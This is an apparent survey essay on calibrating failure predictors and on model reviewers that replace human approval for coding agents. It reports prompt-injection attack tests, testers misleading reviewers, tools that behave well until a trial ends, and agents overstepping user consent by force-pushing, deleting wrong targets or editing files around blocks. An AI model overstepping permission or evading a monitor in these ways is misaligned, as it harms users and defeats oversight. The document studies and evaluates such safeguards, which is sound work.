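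A conformal threshold reliably limits missed failures only if future failures resemble the recorded ones. Feldman and colleagues tested what happens when they don't. In their simulated room, a quadcopter hit different pillars depending on which side it started from. They used 25 recorded crashes to calibrate a warning system to miss at most 5% of crashes, then varied how often the test flights started on each side.

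The miss rate stayed near 5% whatever the mix of crashes in the test flights, as long as the recordings included crashes on both sides, even in a ratio of one to three. If the recordings included crashes on only one side, the miss rate rose as crashes on the other side became more common. So a predictor can handle a change in how often each kind of failure occurs, but not a new kind of failure.

The theory sets a limit on how bad this can get. If *n* is the number of recorded failures and *a* the allowed miss rate, then

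miss rate ≤ *a* + (*n* / (*n* + 1)) × (2*d* − *d*²),

where *d* is the total variation distance between the old and new failures. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. If a quarter of the new failures are of an unrecorded kind, *d* is at most 0.25 and the limit is 47%. For comparison, a predictor that missed all of the new kind and 5% of the old would have a miss rate of 29%. To use this formula, the developer has to know how much the failures have changed, and that is difficult to find out without seeing the new ones.

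In this test the starting positions changed while the quadcopter's policy stayed the same. In another experiment, which is closer to learning from corrections, Feldman and colleagues made the quadcopter avoid the region of states that the warning system flagged. Crashes fell from 52% of flights to 32%, and the remaining ones moved to the corners of the obstacles. By design, none of these crashes were in the flagged region, so the threshold that had been set to miss at most 10% of failures would have missed all of them.

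An agent that learns from an expert probably avoids flagged situations less strictly than this quadcopter did, but the change is in the same direction. The expert corrects the failures that the predictor catches, so the failures that the predictor misses make up a growing share of those that remain. A stable miss rate during training would be surprising unless the predictor learns too.

A variant that kept the original policy did better, crashing in 14% of flights. The quadcopter flew as before until its planned path entered the flagged region, then switched to following a recorded safe flight. The situations before each alarm stayed the same, so the calibration still applied to them. This design suits a finished agent, but an agent in training can't keep its policy fixed.

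The developer could instead collect new failures and recalibrate after each round of training. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) gives the smallest number of labelled cases that each class needs after a shift:

log(δ / 2*K*) / log(1 − *a*), rounded up,

where *K* is the number of classes and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. For two classes, dangerous and safe, with *a* and δ both at 5%, the answer is 86. With any fewer, the only valid rule is to treat every situation as possibly dangerous and always call the expert. If 50 actions in 10,000 are dangerous, the expert would have to label about 17,200 actions to find 86 dangerous ones, and then do it again after the next round.

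The same shortage appears in medicine. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) examined a clinical model that needed nine patients with the condition to set a threshold for a 10% miss rate. Samples of 31 patients contained only about seven on average, and 22% of random samples of 45 still contained fewer than nine. Using more of these patients to set the threshold left fewer to test it.

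### Moving the threshold after every observed error

Online calibration doesn't wait for a new set of recordings. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, adjust a setting λ after every decision:

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ε − ℓₜ).

Here ℓₜ is the loss at step *t*, between 0 and 1, ε is the average loss the developer allows, and η controls the size of the adjustments. A higher λ means bolder behaviour. For a failure predictor, λ can be the threshold, and the loss can be 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. If ε is 5% and η is 0.1, each step without a miss raises the threshold by 0.005 and each miss lowers it by 0.095. The threshold stops drifting when one step in 20 is a miss. This rule sets the rate of misses, unlike FIRE's, which sets only the ratio of false alarms to misses.

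The proof makes no assumption about where the situations come from, so the guarantee survives changes in the agent. It does require some cautious setting, λ_safe, that brings the average loss down to ε within *K* steps. Then, after *t* steps,

average loss ≤ ε + [(λ₁ − λ_safe)/η + *K*] / *t*.

Suppose the threshold starts 0.5 above the safe setting, *K* is 10, and η is 0.1. The extra term is then 15/*t*, so after 1,000 steps the average loss is at most 6.5%.

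This is an elegant answer to distribution shift, but it limits misses as a share of all steps. In the example, 5% of 10,000 steps is 500 misses. Only 50 actions are dangerous, so the predictor could miss all of them and stay within the limit. To limit misses to 5% of the dangerous actions, or 2.5, the developer would have to set ε to 0.025%, and the extra term would still permit another 15. The required safe setting may also not exist, because an expert who recognises 70% of dangers would overlook 15 of the 50 even if the program asked about everything.

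The rule also requires the loss after every step. If the program counts every unchecked action as harmless, the threshold rises by 0.005 each time. After 200 such steps it has risen by 1, the whole range of a score between 0 and 1. FIRE has the same problem, but here the threshold rises even without false alarms.

Lekeufack and colleagues tested their method where losses were easy to observe. In one simulation, a robot had to cross a crowd of pedestrians taken from a real video. The program adjusted how strongly the robot avoided people, to keep it an average of two metres from the nearest person.

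| Planner | Time to cross | Collision |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores people | 8.6 s | Yes |
| Conformal Decision Theory, smallest adjustments | 20.0 s | Yes |
| Conformal Decision Theory, three larger sizes of adjustment | 16.2–17.4 s | No |
| Online calibration of pedestrian forecasts | 24.7–27.2 s | Yes |
| Most cautious setting | Never arrived | No |

In the fastest collision-free run, the robot still came within 1.3 metres of someone. The guarantee allows this because it limits only the average. In another simulation, the program controlled the speed of a conveyor belt and kept failed grasps to 5% or less. Neither test involved hidden misses, because a robot can measure its distance from a pedestrian and count the items it drops.

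### Feedback that arrives only sometimes

Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, adapted online calibration to an expert who is only sometimes watching. Their algorithm, ConformalDAgger, puts an interval around each action the robot plans and calls the expert when the interval becomes too wide. It adjusts the width *q* by

*q*ₜ₊₁ = *q*ₜ + (γₜ / *p*ₜ)(errₜ − α) × obsₜ.

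The value of obsₜ is 1 if the program sees the expert's action and 0 otherwise, so unseen steps change nothing. The value of errₜ is 1 if the expert's action lies outside the interval, α is the allowed share of such errors, and γₜ is the step size. Dividing by *p*ₜ, the probability of seeing the expert's action, makes up for the unseen steps. If that probability is 20%, each observed step counts five times as much.

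This avoids the one-way drift, provided the program knows *p*ₜ. An expert who steps in only after noticing trouble doesn't fit the model, because the chance of an observation depends on the error itself. Zhao and colleagues solved this in their hardware test with random checks, in which the interface prompted the human at random 20% of the time. Over 10,000 actions, checks at that rate would prompt the expert about 2,000 times, nearly as many queries as at the low threshold, even without counting the agent's own requests.

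In simulation, a robot carried a cup to a goal, and the expert changed the goal partway through training. The expert's share of the work rose from about 20% to 60% under ConformalDAgger, but only to about 30% under EnsembleDAgger, which relies on disagreement between copies of the policy. When the goal changed, the expert's actions fell outside ConformalDAgger's intervals 40% of the time, compared with 100% for EnsembleDAgger. The rates later settled at 20% and 40%. On a real robot arm that wiped a whiteboard, requests for help increased under ConformalDAgger when the expert switched from straight strokes to zigzags, and the retrained robot made clearer zigzags than robots trained with EnsembleDAgger or SafeDAgger.

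These are good results for detecting a change in what the expert wants. They are less informative about danger, since an action can differ from the expert's and be harmless. When the robot's starting position changed instead of the expert's goal, ConformalDAgger did about as well as the other methods. Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that their guarantee applies to the long run, whereas robots work for limited periods.

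Later work has reduced the feedback further. In *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) and *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026), the program gets only partial feedback but still learns something from the decisions it makes alone. In *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026), at each step the program either asks the expert or gives an answer and never learns whether it was right.

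The answer is a set of labels that should include the correct one. The program asks at random and uses each reply to work out how every possible threshold would have done on that case. Over *T* steps it asks on a share *T*^(−1/3) of them. With *M* candidate thresholds, the expected share of steps on which it gives a set containing the right label is at least

β − (2√(ln *M*) + 1) / *T*^(1/3),

where β is a number between 0 and 1 that the developer chooses. Here are the values for 32 thresholds.

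| Steps | Share of steps with a query | Guaranteed coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.6% | β minus 22 percentage points |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | β minus 4.7 percentage points |

Skalse and colleagues tried this with a classifier that monitored prompts to a language model, labeling each as safe or as one of 13 kinds of risk. The classifier was trained only on ordinary prompts, and its accuracy fell from 79% on those to 59% on prompts rewritten to evade detection. With expert labels for about 5% of the prompts, coverage stayed above the guaranteed level. An older method that used every label gave slightly smaller sets for the same coverage.

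This is the strongest evidence so far that a program can calibrate itself from a few random checks. But as with Conformal Decision Theory, the guarantee averages over safe and dangerous cases together. If one action in 200 is dangerous, a program that labels every action safe is right 99.5% of the time. The proof also assumes a fixed classifier and a sequence of cases that doesn't depend on what the program does. A learning agent breaks the second assumption whenever an expert's answer changes its policy and therefore the situations it encounters.

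### Retraining the predictor on interventions

The failure predictor can be retrained as the agent learns. Liu, Dass and colleagues (2023) did this in *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning*, which extends a robot-learning system called Sirius. A human watches the whole first round and takes over when the robot seems about to fail. The program labels the moments just before each takeover as failures and trains a classifier on them. After every round, it retrains both the classifier and the robot's policy.

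The monitor also simulates 200 possible ten-step futures and averages the classifier's predictions for them. It calls the human if at least five of the last ten states look likely to lead to failure, or if the predicted states are too far from anything in the human's demonstrations. The table shows how often the robot and human together completed each task.

| Task | Sirius monitor, round 2 | Sirius monitor, round 3 | ThriftyDAgger, round 2 | ThriftyDAgger, round 3 |
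|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nut assembly (simulated) | 98.5% | 100% | 90.0% | 88.1% |
| Threading (simulated) | 93.2% | 98.7% | 75.6% | 77.5% |
| Packing coffee pods (real) | 83.5% | 92.5% | 50.9% | 57.5% |
| Gear assembly (real) | 80.0% | 82.9% | 62.0% | 70.0% |

Liu and colleagues could count these failures without watching every step, because an unassembled gear is still there at the end. They also had a human watch complete runs and compared the moments the human considered failures with those the monitor flagged. The human and the monitor both flagged between 21% and 32% of the moments that either one flagged, while the best competing method reached 20%. The monitor's calls for help were useful in most attempts, but their timing did not closely match the human's judgment of when the danger occurred.

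After the first round, the human watches only when the monitor calls, so new failure labels come only from situations the monitor has flagged. If a new kind of failure triggers no call, its steps can enter the training data as normal behaviour. The check for unfamiliar states reduces this risk, but it won't reveal the monitor's blind spots. Each task also had only one human, and the tasks were slow, with mistakes that were fairly easy to correct.

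### How to test whether the counts are right

A decisive experiment would compare each method's estimate of the miss rate with the true rate over several rounds of training. In a simulator, the experimenters could record every dangerous action but give the program only the labels a real expert would have supplied. Halfway through, they could introduce one new danger that the agent can recognise and another that it cannot distinguish from a safe situation. On a real robot, a second team could review complete recordings afterwards.

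The experimenters should report misses as a share of dangerous situations, separately for each round and kind of danger. They should also vary how common danger is. Developers can already count misses from the outcomes if one attempt in five fails and the failure is visible at the end. But if one action in 200 is dangerous and leaves no trace, an accurate count from a few hundred checks would require an extra assumption, such as that most misses score just below the threshold. The experiment could test that assumption by showing where the misses scored after each round of corrections.

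## Can a model take over most of the expert's reviews?

Expert fatigue and uncounted misses would matter less if a language model could do most of the reviewing. A model doesn't tire, and it could do 3,000 random checks in far less time than a human team. A developer who caps the expert's workload could keep the whole budget for the hardest cases. A developer who caps misses could lower the threshold, because most of the extra queries would never reach a person. The few remaining queries might get more careful answers where the expert's reactions set the threshold. A developer who accepts no misses would gain the least, since the model would have to be perfect before the expert could stop watching. The Blocker, a forerunner from 2017, had to meet the same standard.

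The best evidence comes from coding agents, because Anthropic and OpenAI have both let a model replace human approval and have published the model's error rates. The model behind a coding agent usually stays the same until the next release, so the reviewer faces a fairly stable agent. A robot that retrains after every round would be harder to review, because its mistakes would change and it might learn which actions get past the reviewer, as the Road Runner agent did.

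### How auto mode reviews an action

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes a mode in which a second model, the classifier, approves or blocks the coding agent's actions in place of the user. An action goes through up to four steps:

1. Fixed rules allow actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files. Users can add narrow exceptions of their own.
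2. Fixed rules also allow edits to files inside the project, because the user can inspect and undo them later.
3. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a fast first stage, which answers yes or no without any reasoning. Its instructions tell it to lean towards blocking.
4. If the first stage flags the action, a slower second stage reasons through the same information and makes the final decision.

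The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which could persuade it to approve something, or the results of the commands, which could contain malicious instructions from a web page or file. But without the results, if the agent cancels a job the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found that job in a list or made it up.

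A block usually takes none of the user's time. The agent receives the reason for the block and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, control returns to the user. If no user is present, the session ends.

### What the second stage saves and costs

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, 52 real "overeager" actions where the agent went beyond what the user would have approved, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside the company.

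| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Blocks per 10,000 safe actions | 850 | 40 |
| Miss rate, real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Miss rate, synthetic data leaks | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only release actions that the first stage flagged, so it can reduce false alarms but can't reduce misses. Without it, auto mode would be hard to use. At a false-alarm rate of 8.5%, a session would reach the limit of 20 blocks after about 235 safe actions on average, compared with 5,000 at 0.4%.

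In the earlier example of 10,000 actions with 50 dangerous ones, the second stage would remove about 806 false alarms and add about five misses, so it is worth having unless a miss is worse than about 155 false alarms. Losing a production database is surely worse than that, since most false alarms here only make the agent retry and don't affect the user. For work that could destroy a production database, the stricter first stage might be better on its own.

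The miss rate is much less certain than the false-alarm rate because it comes from only 52 dangerous actions, while the false-alarm rate comes from 10,000 actions. The 17% miss rate represents about nine misses, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. For the first stage alone, the interval is about 2% to 17%. The 0.4% false-alarm rate is accurate to about 0.1 percentage points. Anthropic therefore knows how many false alarms the second stage removes much more precisely than how many additional dangerous actions it misses.

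The 52 cases may also be easier than average. They come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so they exclude dangerous actions that nobody noticed. This is the one-sided feedback problem again, and it probably makes the 17% figure too low.

The expert could check the actions that the first stage flags and the second releases. In the example, that would be about 811 queries, only five of which would involve danger. A person who caught 13.6% of dangers, like the testers in Anthropic's study, would probably catch at most one of the five. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a simpler version of this arrangement that Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, had started to build. His prototype used a small model to approve the routine 90% of actions and sent sensitive ones to a human. He shelved it when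 auto mode came out.

### Danger is easier to judge than consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the agent might then force-push, which overwrites the project's shared history. The classifier can identify a force-push from the command, but the user may not have said whether "clean up" includes one. The classifier also sometimes treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one later. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewriting the classifier's instructions, but every fix it found did more harm than good.

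A model can judge consent well if somebody writes down exactly what the consent covers. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eight reviewing systems on the same operations with and without valid permission, such as a refund requested under an active delegation and the same refund requested after the delegation was withdrawn. Two of the systems judged all 160 test cases correctly. A content-safety filter, included for comparison, allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden requests because it looks for harmful content, not missing permission. None of the eight was Claude Code's or Codex's own reviewer, and the tests spelled out permissions far more clearly than most users do.

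Adding a second reviewer did not help much. In another test by Jing and colleagues, one model wrongly approved only one of 448 forbidden requests. Requiring a second model to agree eliminated that error, but the second model also blocked 171 legitimate requests. They also found a reviewer that let no forbidden operation through, mainly because most of its answers were in an unreadable format and the system blocked the operation each time. It allowed only ten of 80 legitimate requests, compared with 71 after they fixed the format.

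A developer can tell the classifier never to approve certain actions, even if the user asks for them. Anthropic has since designated a category of these, called "hard denies", which includes sending secrets outside the company. Users who want such an action must leave auto mode or run the command themselves. This works for actions almost nobody wants, but it is less suited to actions people often want, such as deleting an old branch.

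### An independent test with ambiguous instructions

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode in April on instructions that left the target or scope unclear. They wrote 128 requests to delete old code branches, cancel jobs, restart services or clean up stored files. Some requests named the exact target, while others were closer to "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention". In each case the system also contained similar items that the agent had no permission to touch. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and another model judged whether the user had permitted each one.

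| | Dangerous actions | Missed | Safe actions | Blocked by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All actions | 142 | 115 (81.0%) | 111 | 22 (19.8%) |
| Actions the classifier evaluated | 91 | 64 (70.3%) | 69 | 22 (31.9%) |
| File edits allowed by rule | 51 | 51 (100%) | 42 | 0 |

More than a third of the actions never reached the classifier, because they were edits to files inside the project. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting a stored item, it often edited the file that listed the items. Auto mode allows such edits because the user can undo them, but that helps little if the file controls a live system.

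Of the actions it evaluated, the classifier blocked 30% of the dangerous ones and 32% of the safe ones, which is no better than chance. These rates differed widely between tasks, though. When the agent cancelled jobs, auto mode blocked 15 of 32 dangerous actions and only 6 of 57 safe ones. When it restarted services, auto mode blocked 1 of 4 dangerous actions and 13 of 40 safe ones.

These results don't contradict Anthropic's 17% miss rate. A miss rate is an average over the dangers tested, and a reviewer can catch most flagrant dangers while missing most borderline ones. Ji and colleagues deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side, so their test consists almost entirely of the consent questions that Anthropic had found difficult. The safe actions were also close to the line, which helps explain why the false-alarm rate was 31.9% instead of 0.4%. Ji and colleagues also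 attribute the gap to the different workloads.

The classifier's miss rate for a given user depends on which kinds of dangerous action that user's agents take. If a fifth of those actions were like the ones the classifier evaluated in the stress test and the rest were like Anthropic's 52, it would miss about 28%. Nobody has published the proportions for ordinary users. The rate is likely to be nearer the stress test's at a company whose staff give agents brief instructions about shared servers than at one whose agents work on a single person's project.

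The stress test has two limitations. A model labelled the actions, and a human who checked 50 of them agreed with the model on 44. The test also had no human reviewer for comparison, and an attentive user would presumably know which jobs were theirs. The closest evidence on human reviewers is Yan's experiment, in which people who decided on every action blocked about 60% of the assistant's overreach, but that experiment involved emails and purchases instead of servers.

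Several members of the group later measured how often agents overstep when nobody reviews them. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, gave 2,208 versions of 69 tasks to five combinations of agent and model. They scored the results with fixed rules, so the doubt about a model's labels doesn't apply here. In the runs where the agent acted, it touched the wrong thing or did more than necessary 56% to 68% of the time. Warnings that an action would affect shared or production systems hardly made the agents less likely to act. If vague instructions lead to this many dangerous proposals, asking the user one question before work starts could help more than reviewing each action afterwards.

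### When the command looks harmless

Even a clear instruction can lead to an action that a reviewer can't judge. `make clean` is a routine command that deletes temporary files, but a file in the project determines what it deletes. The command looks the same even if that file makes it delete the source code.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, tested auto mode on this problem in October. They took 682 tasks from an existing benchmark in which an ordinary request can cause harm, and built another 102 in which a tool the user asks for secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each of the 102 had a "safe twin" with the same request and command but a harmless tool.

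They compared auto mode with their own system, Caper, which runs each command in an isolated copy of the project, records which files it changes and which connections it attempts, and gives a reviewing model a short report. If the reviewer blocks the command, Caper restores the copy to its earlier state. The table shows the share of tasks that ended in harm and the share of safe twins that the reviewer blocked.

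| | Harm, existing benchmark | Harm, hidden in a tool | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper, in place of auto mode's classifier | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |

Auto mode reduced harm only modestly in both sets. Claude Code's users may get different results, because the agent ran on GLM-5.3-Flash and the classifier on GPT-5.6 Luna, and neither is an Anthropic model. The runs without a reviewer also used different software around the agent. The last two rows are a fairer comparison because both used the same agent and reviewing model.

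A stricter reviewer would not have closed the gap. When Wu and colleagues gave their own reviewer the full conversation but no report of the command's effects, harm from hidden tools fell to 17.6%, but the reviewer blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. Adding the report raised the whole ROC curve, with harm at 7.8% and 1.0% of the safe twins blocked.

Wu and colleagues were testing their own invention, partly on tasks they had designed to show its advantage. Caper can't undo a message that has already left the computer, so it has to cut off network access during the trial run. A malicious tool could behave well until it detects that the trial is over. The approach also requires actions that can be undone, which rules out most of what a robot arm does outside a simulator.

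### OpenAI's reviewer at the edge of the sandbox

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can edit the project's files but can't reach the network. When it needs to do something outside the sandbox, it asks for approval. A setting determines whether the request goes to the user or to a separate reviewing agent, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation.

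*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that, of a typical 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The automatic reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of those seven and stopped to ask the user about the other three. With manual approval, the user would have had to answer all 720 requests. OpenAI puts the overall reduction in stops at roughly 200-fold.

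Most of the reduction in reviews comes from the sandbox, which keeps 93% of actions away from any reviewer. But this means the reviewer never receives an action that does its damage inside the sandbox, a gap like the one Ji and colleagues found in auto mode. Wu and colleagues left Codex out of their comparison because most of the harms they tested would not have reached its reviewer.

OpenAI's internal records contain too few dangerous actions to measure a miss rate, so Trębacz and colleagues used synthetic ones. The reviewer missed 9.7% of overeager actions. That rate isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 17%, which comes from real cases. Anthropic's classifier did better on synthetic cases than on real ones, although the synthetic cases were attempts to leak data. Trębacz and colleagues add that testers misled the reviewer into approving commands, and that it offers no protection against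 a model that hides its intentions well.

Anthropic paid an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test both products against instructions planted in web pages and other outside content. None of 720 attacks succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Claude models with no reviewer, so there were almost no successful attacks for auto mode to prevent. The test is better evidence for OpenAI's reviewer, because 19.03% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol without it. The test used the July version of Codex, and OpenAI has since updated its reviewer. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about such attacks, said he would like more independent confirmation of Anthropic's result.

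In a separate pilot with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, Anthropic used successful attacks to improve the classifier. Its miss rate on synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never been given, the improved version caught about half of those the original had missed, but missed about 2% of those the original had caught.

### How much a person adds

Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers on 14 August 2026. From version 2.1.283, it is the starting mode for terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) explains that if a project's settings specify auto mode, Claude Code ignores that setting and starts in the built-in mode, even if the user has chosen another mode in their own settings. Because the built-in mode is now auto mode,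 a downloaded project could apparently remove the approval prompts for a user who had chosen manual approval in their own settings.

The main argument for the change is the study of 1,053 testers. Anthropic compared the testers with the classifier on each planted command.

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

The testers added six catches to the classifier's 937, raising the combined catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. They caught 15% of the commands that the classifier caught but only 5% of those it missed, so the commands that were hard for the classifier seem to have been hard for people too. If people also caught only 5% of the missed dangers in the 10,000-action example, with the classifier missing 17% of the dangers, a person who reviewed everything it allowed would answer more than 9,900 queries and catch,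 on average, less than one more danger.

That is strong evidence against asking an inattentive person to approve everything, but much weaker evidence about consent. The planted commands were plainly dangerous, and the testers were working on somebody else's project, so they had no private knowledge of what they wanted. A real user has that knowledge, and the classifier lacks it when it misreads a vague request.

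Anthropic also examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. Of these, 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But a model graded the harm, and users choose their own mode. Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to production systems. If users follow that advice, manual sessions will include more of the work in which serious harm is possible, whoever reviews it.

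Anthropic still gives that advice, and it conceded in its March post that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reads every request. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the payroll company Gusto, told Vorwerck that he uses auto mode for most of his work but checks each action himself when a session touches production infrastructure. His practice is consistent with the head-to-head result, because reviewing a few actions whose consequences you understand is very different from answering your fiftieth routine prompt. Nobody has measured how many dangers a person like Kunsman catches.

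### Testing the reviewer on people's own work

To find out, experimenters would have to test developers on their own projects over weeks of normal work. They could randomly assign each session to manual approval, a model reviewer, or a model reviewer that asks the developer before any destructive action that the request didn't name. Random assignment would prevent risky work from collecting in one group. The third arrangement would show whether developers answer well when they get only a few questions, all about what they meant.

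The experimenters would also plant dangerous proposals and intercept them before they ran. Some should be dangerous for any user, and others only because this user hadn't agreed to them. The owner could decide later, without time pressure, whether they would have wanted each one. Misses should include dangerous actions that a rule or a sandbox let through without review. The experimenters would need around 600 dangerous actions for each arrangement to estimate a miss rate of about 17% to within three percentage points, which is more than ten times as many as Anthropic had.

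For an agent that is still learning, researchers would have to repeat the test after each round of training without changing the reviewer model. If the model's miss rate rose from round to round, the agent would be learning what the model lets through, and the expert could not hand over the reviews permanently.
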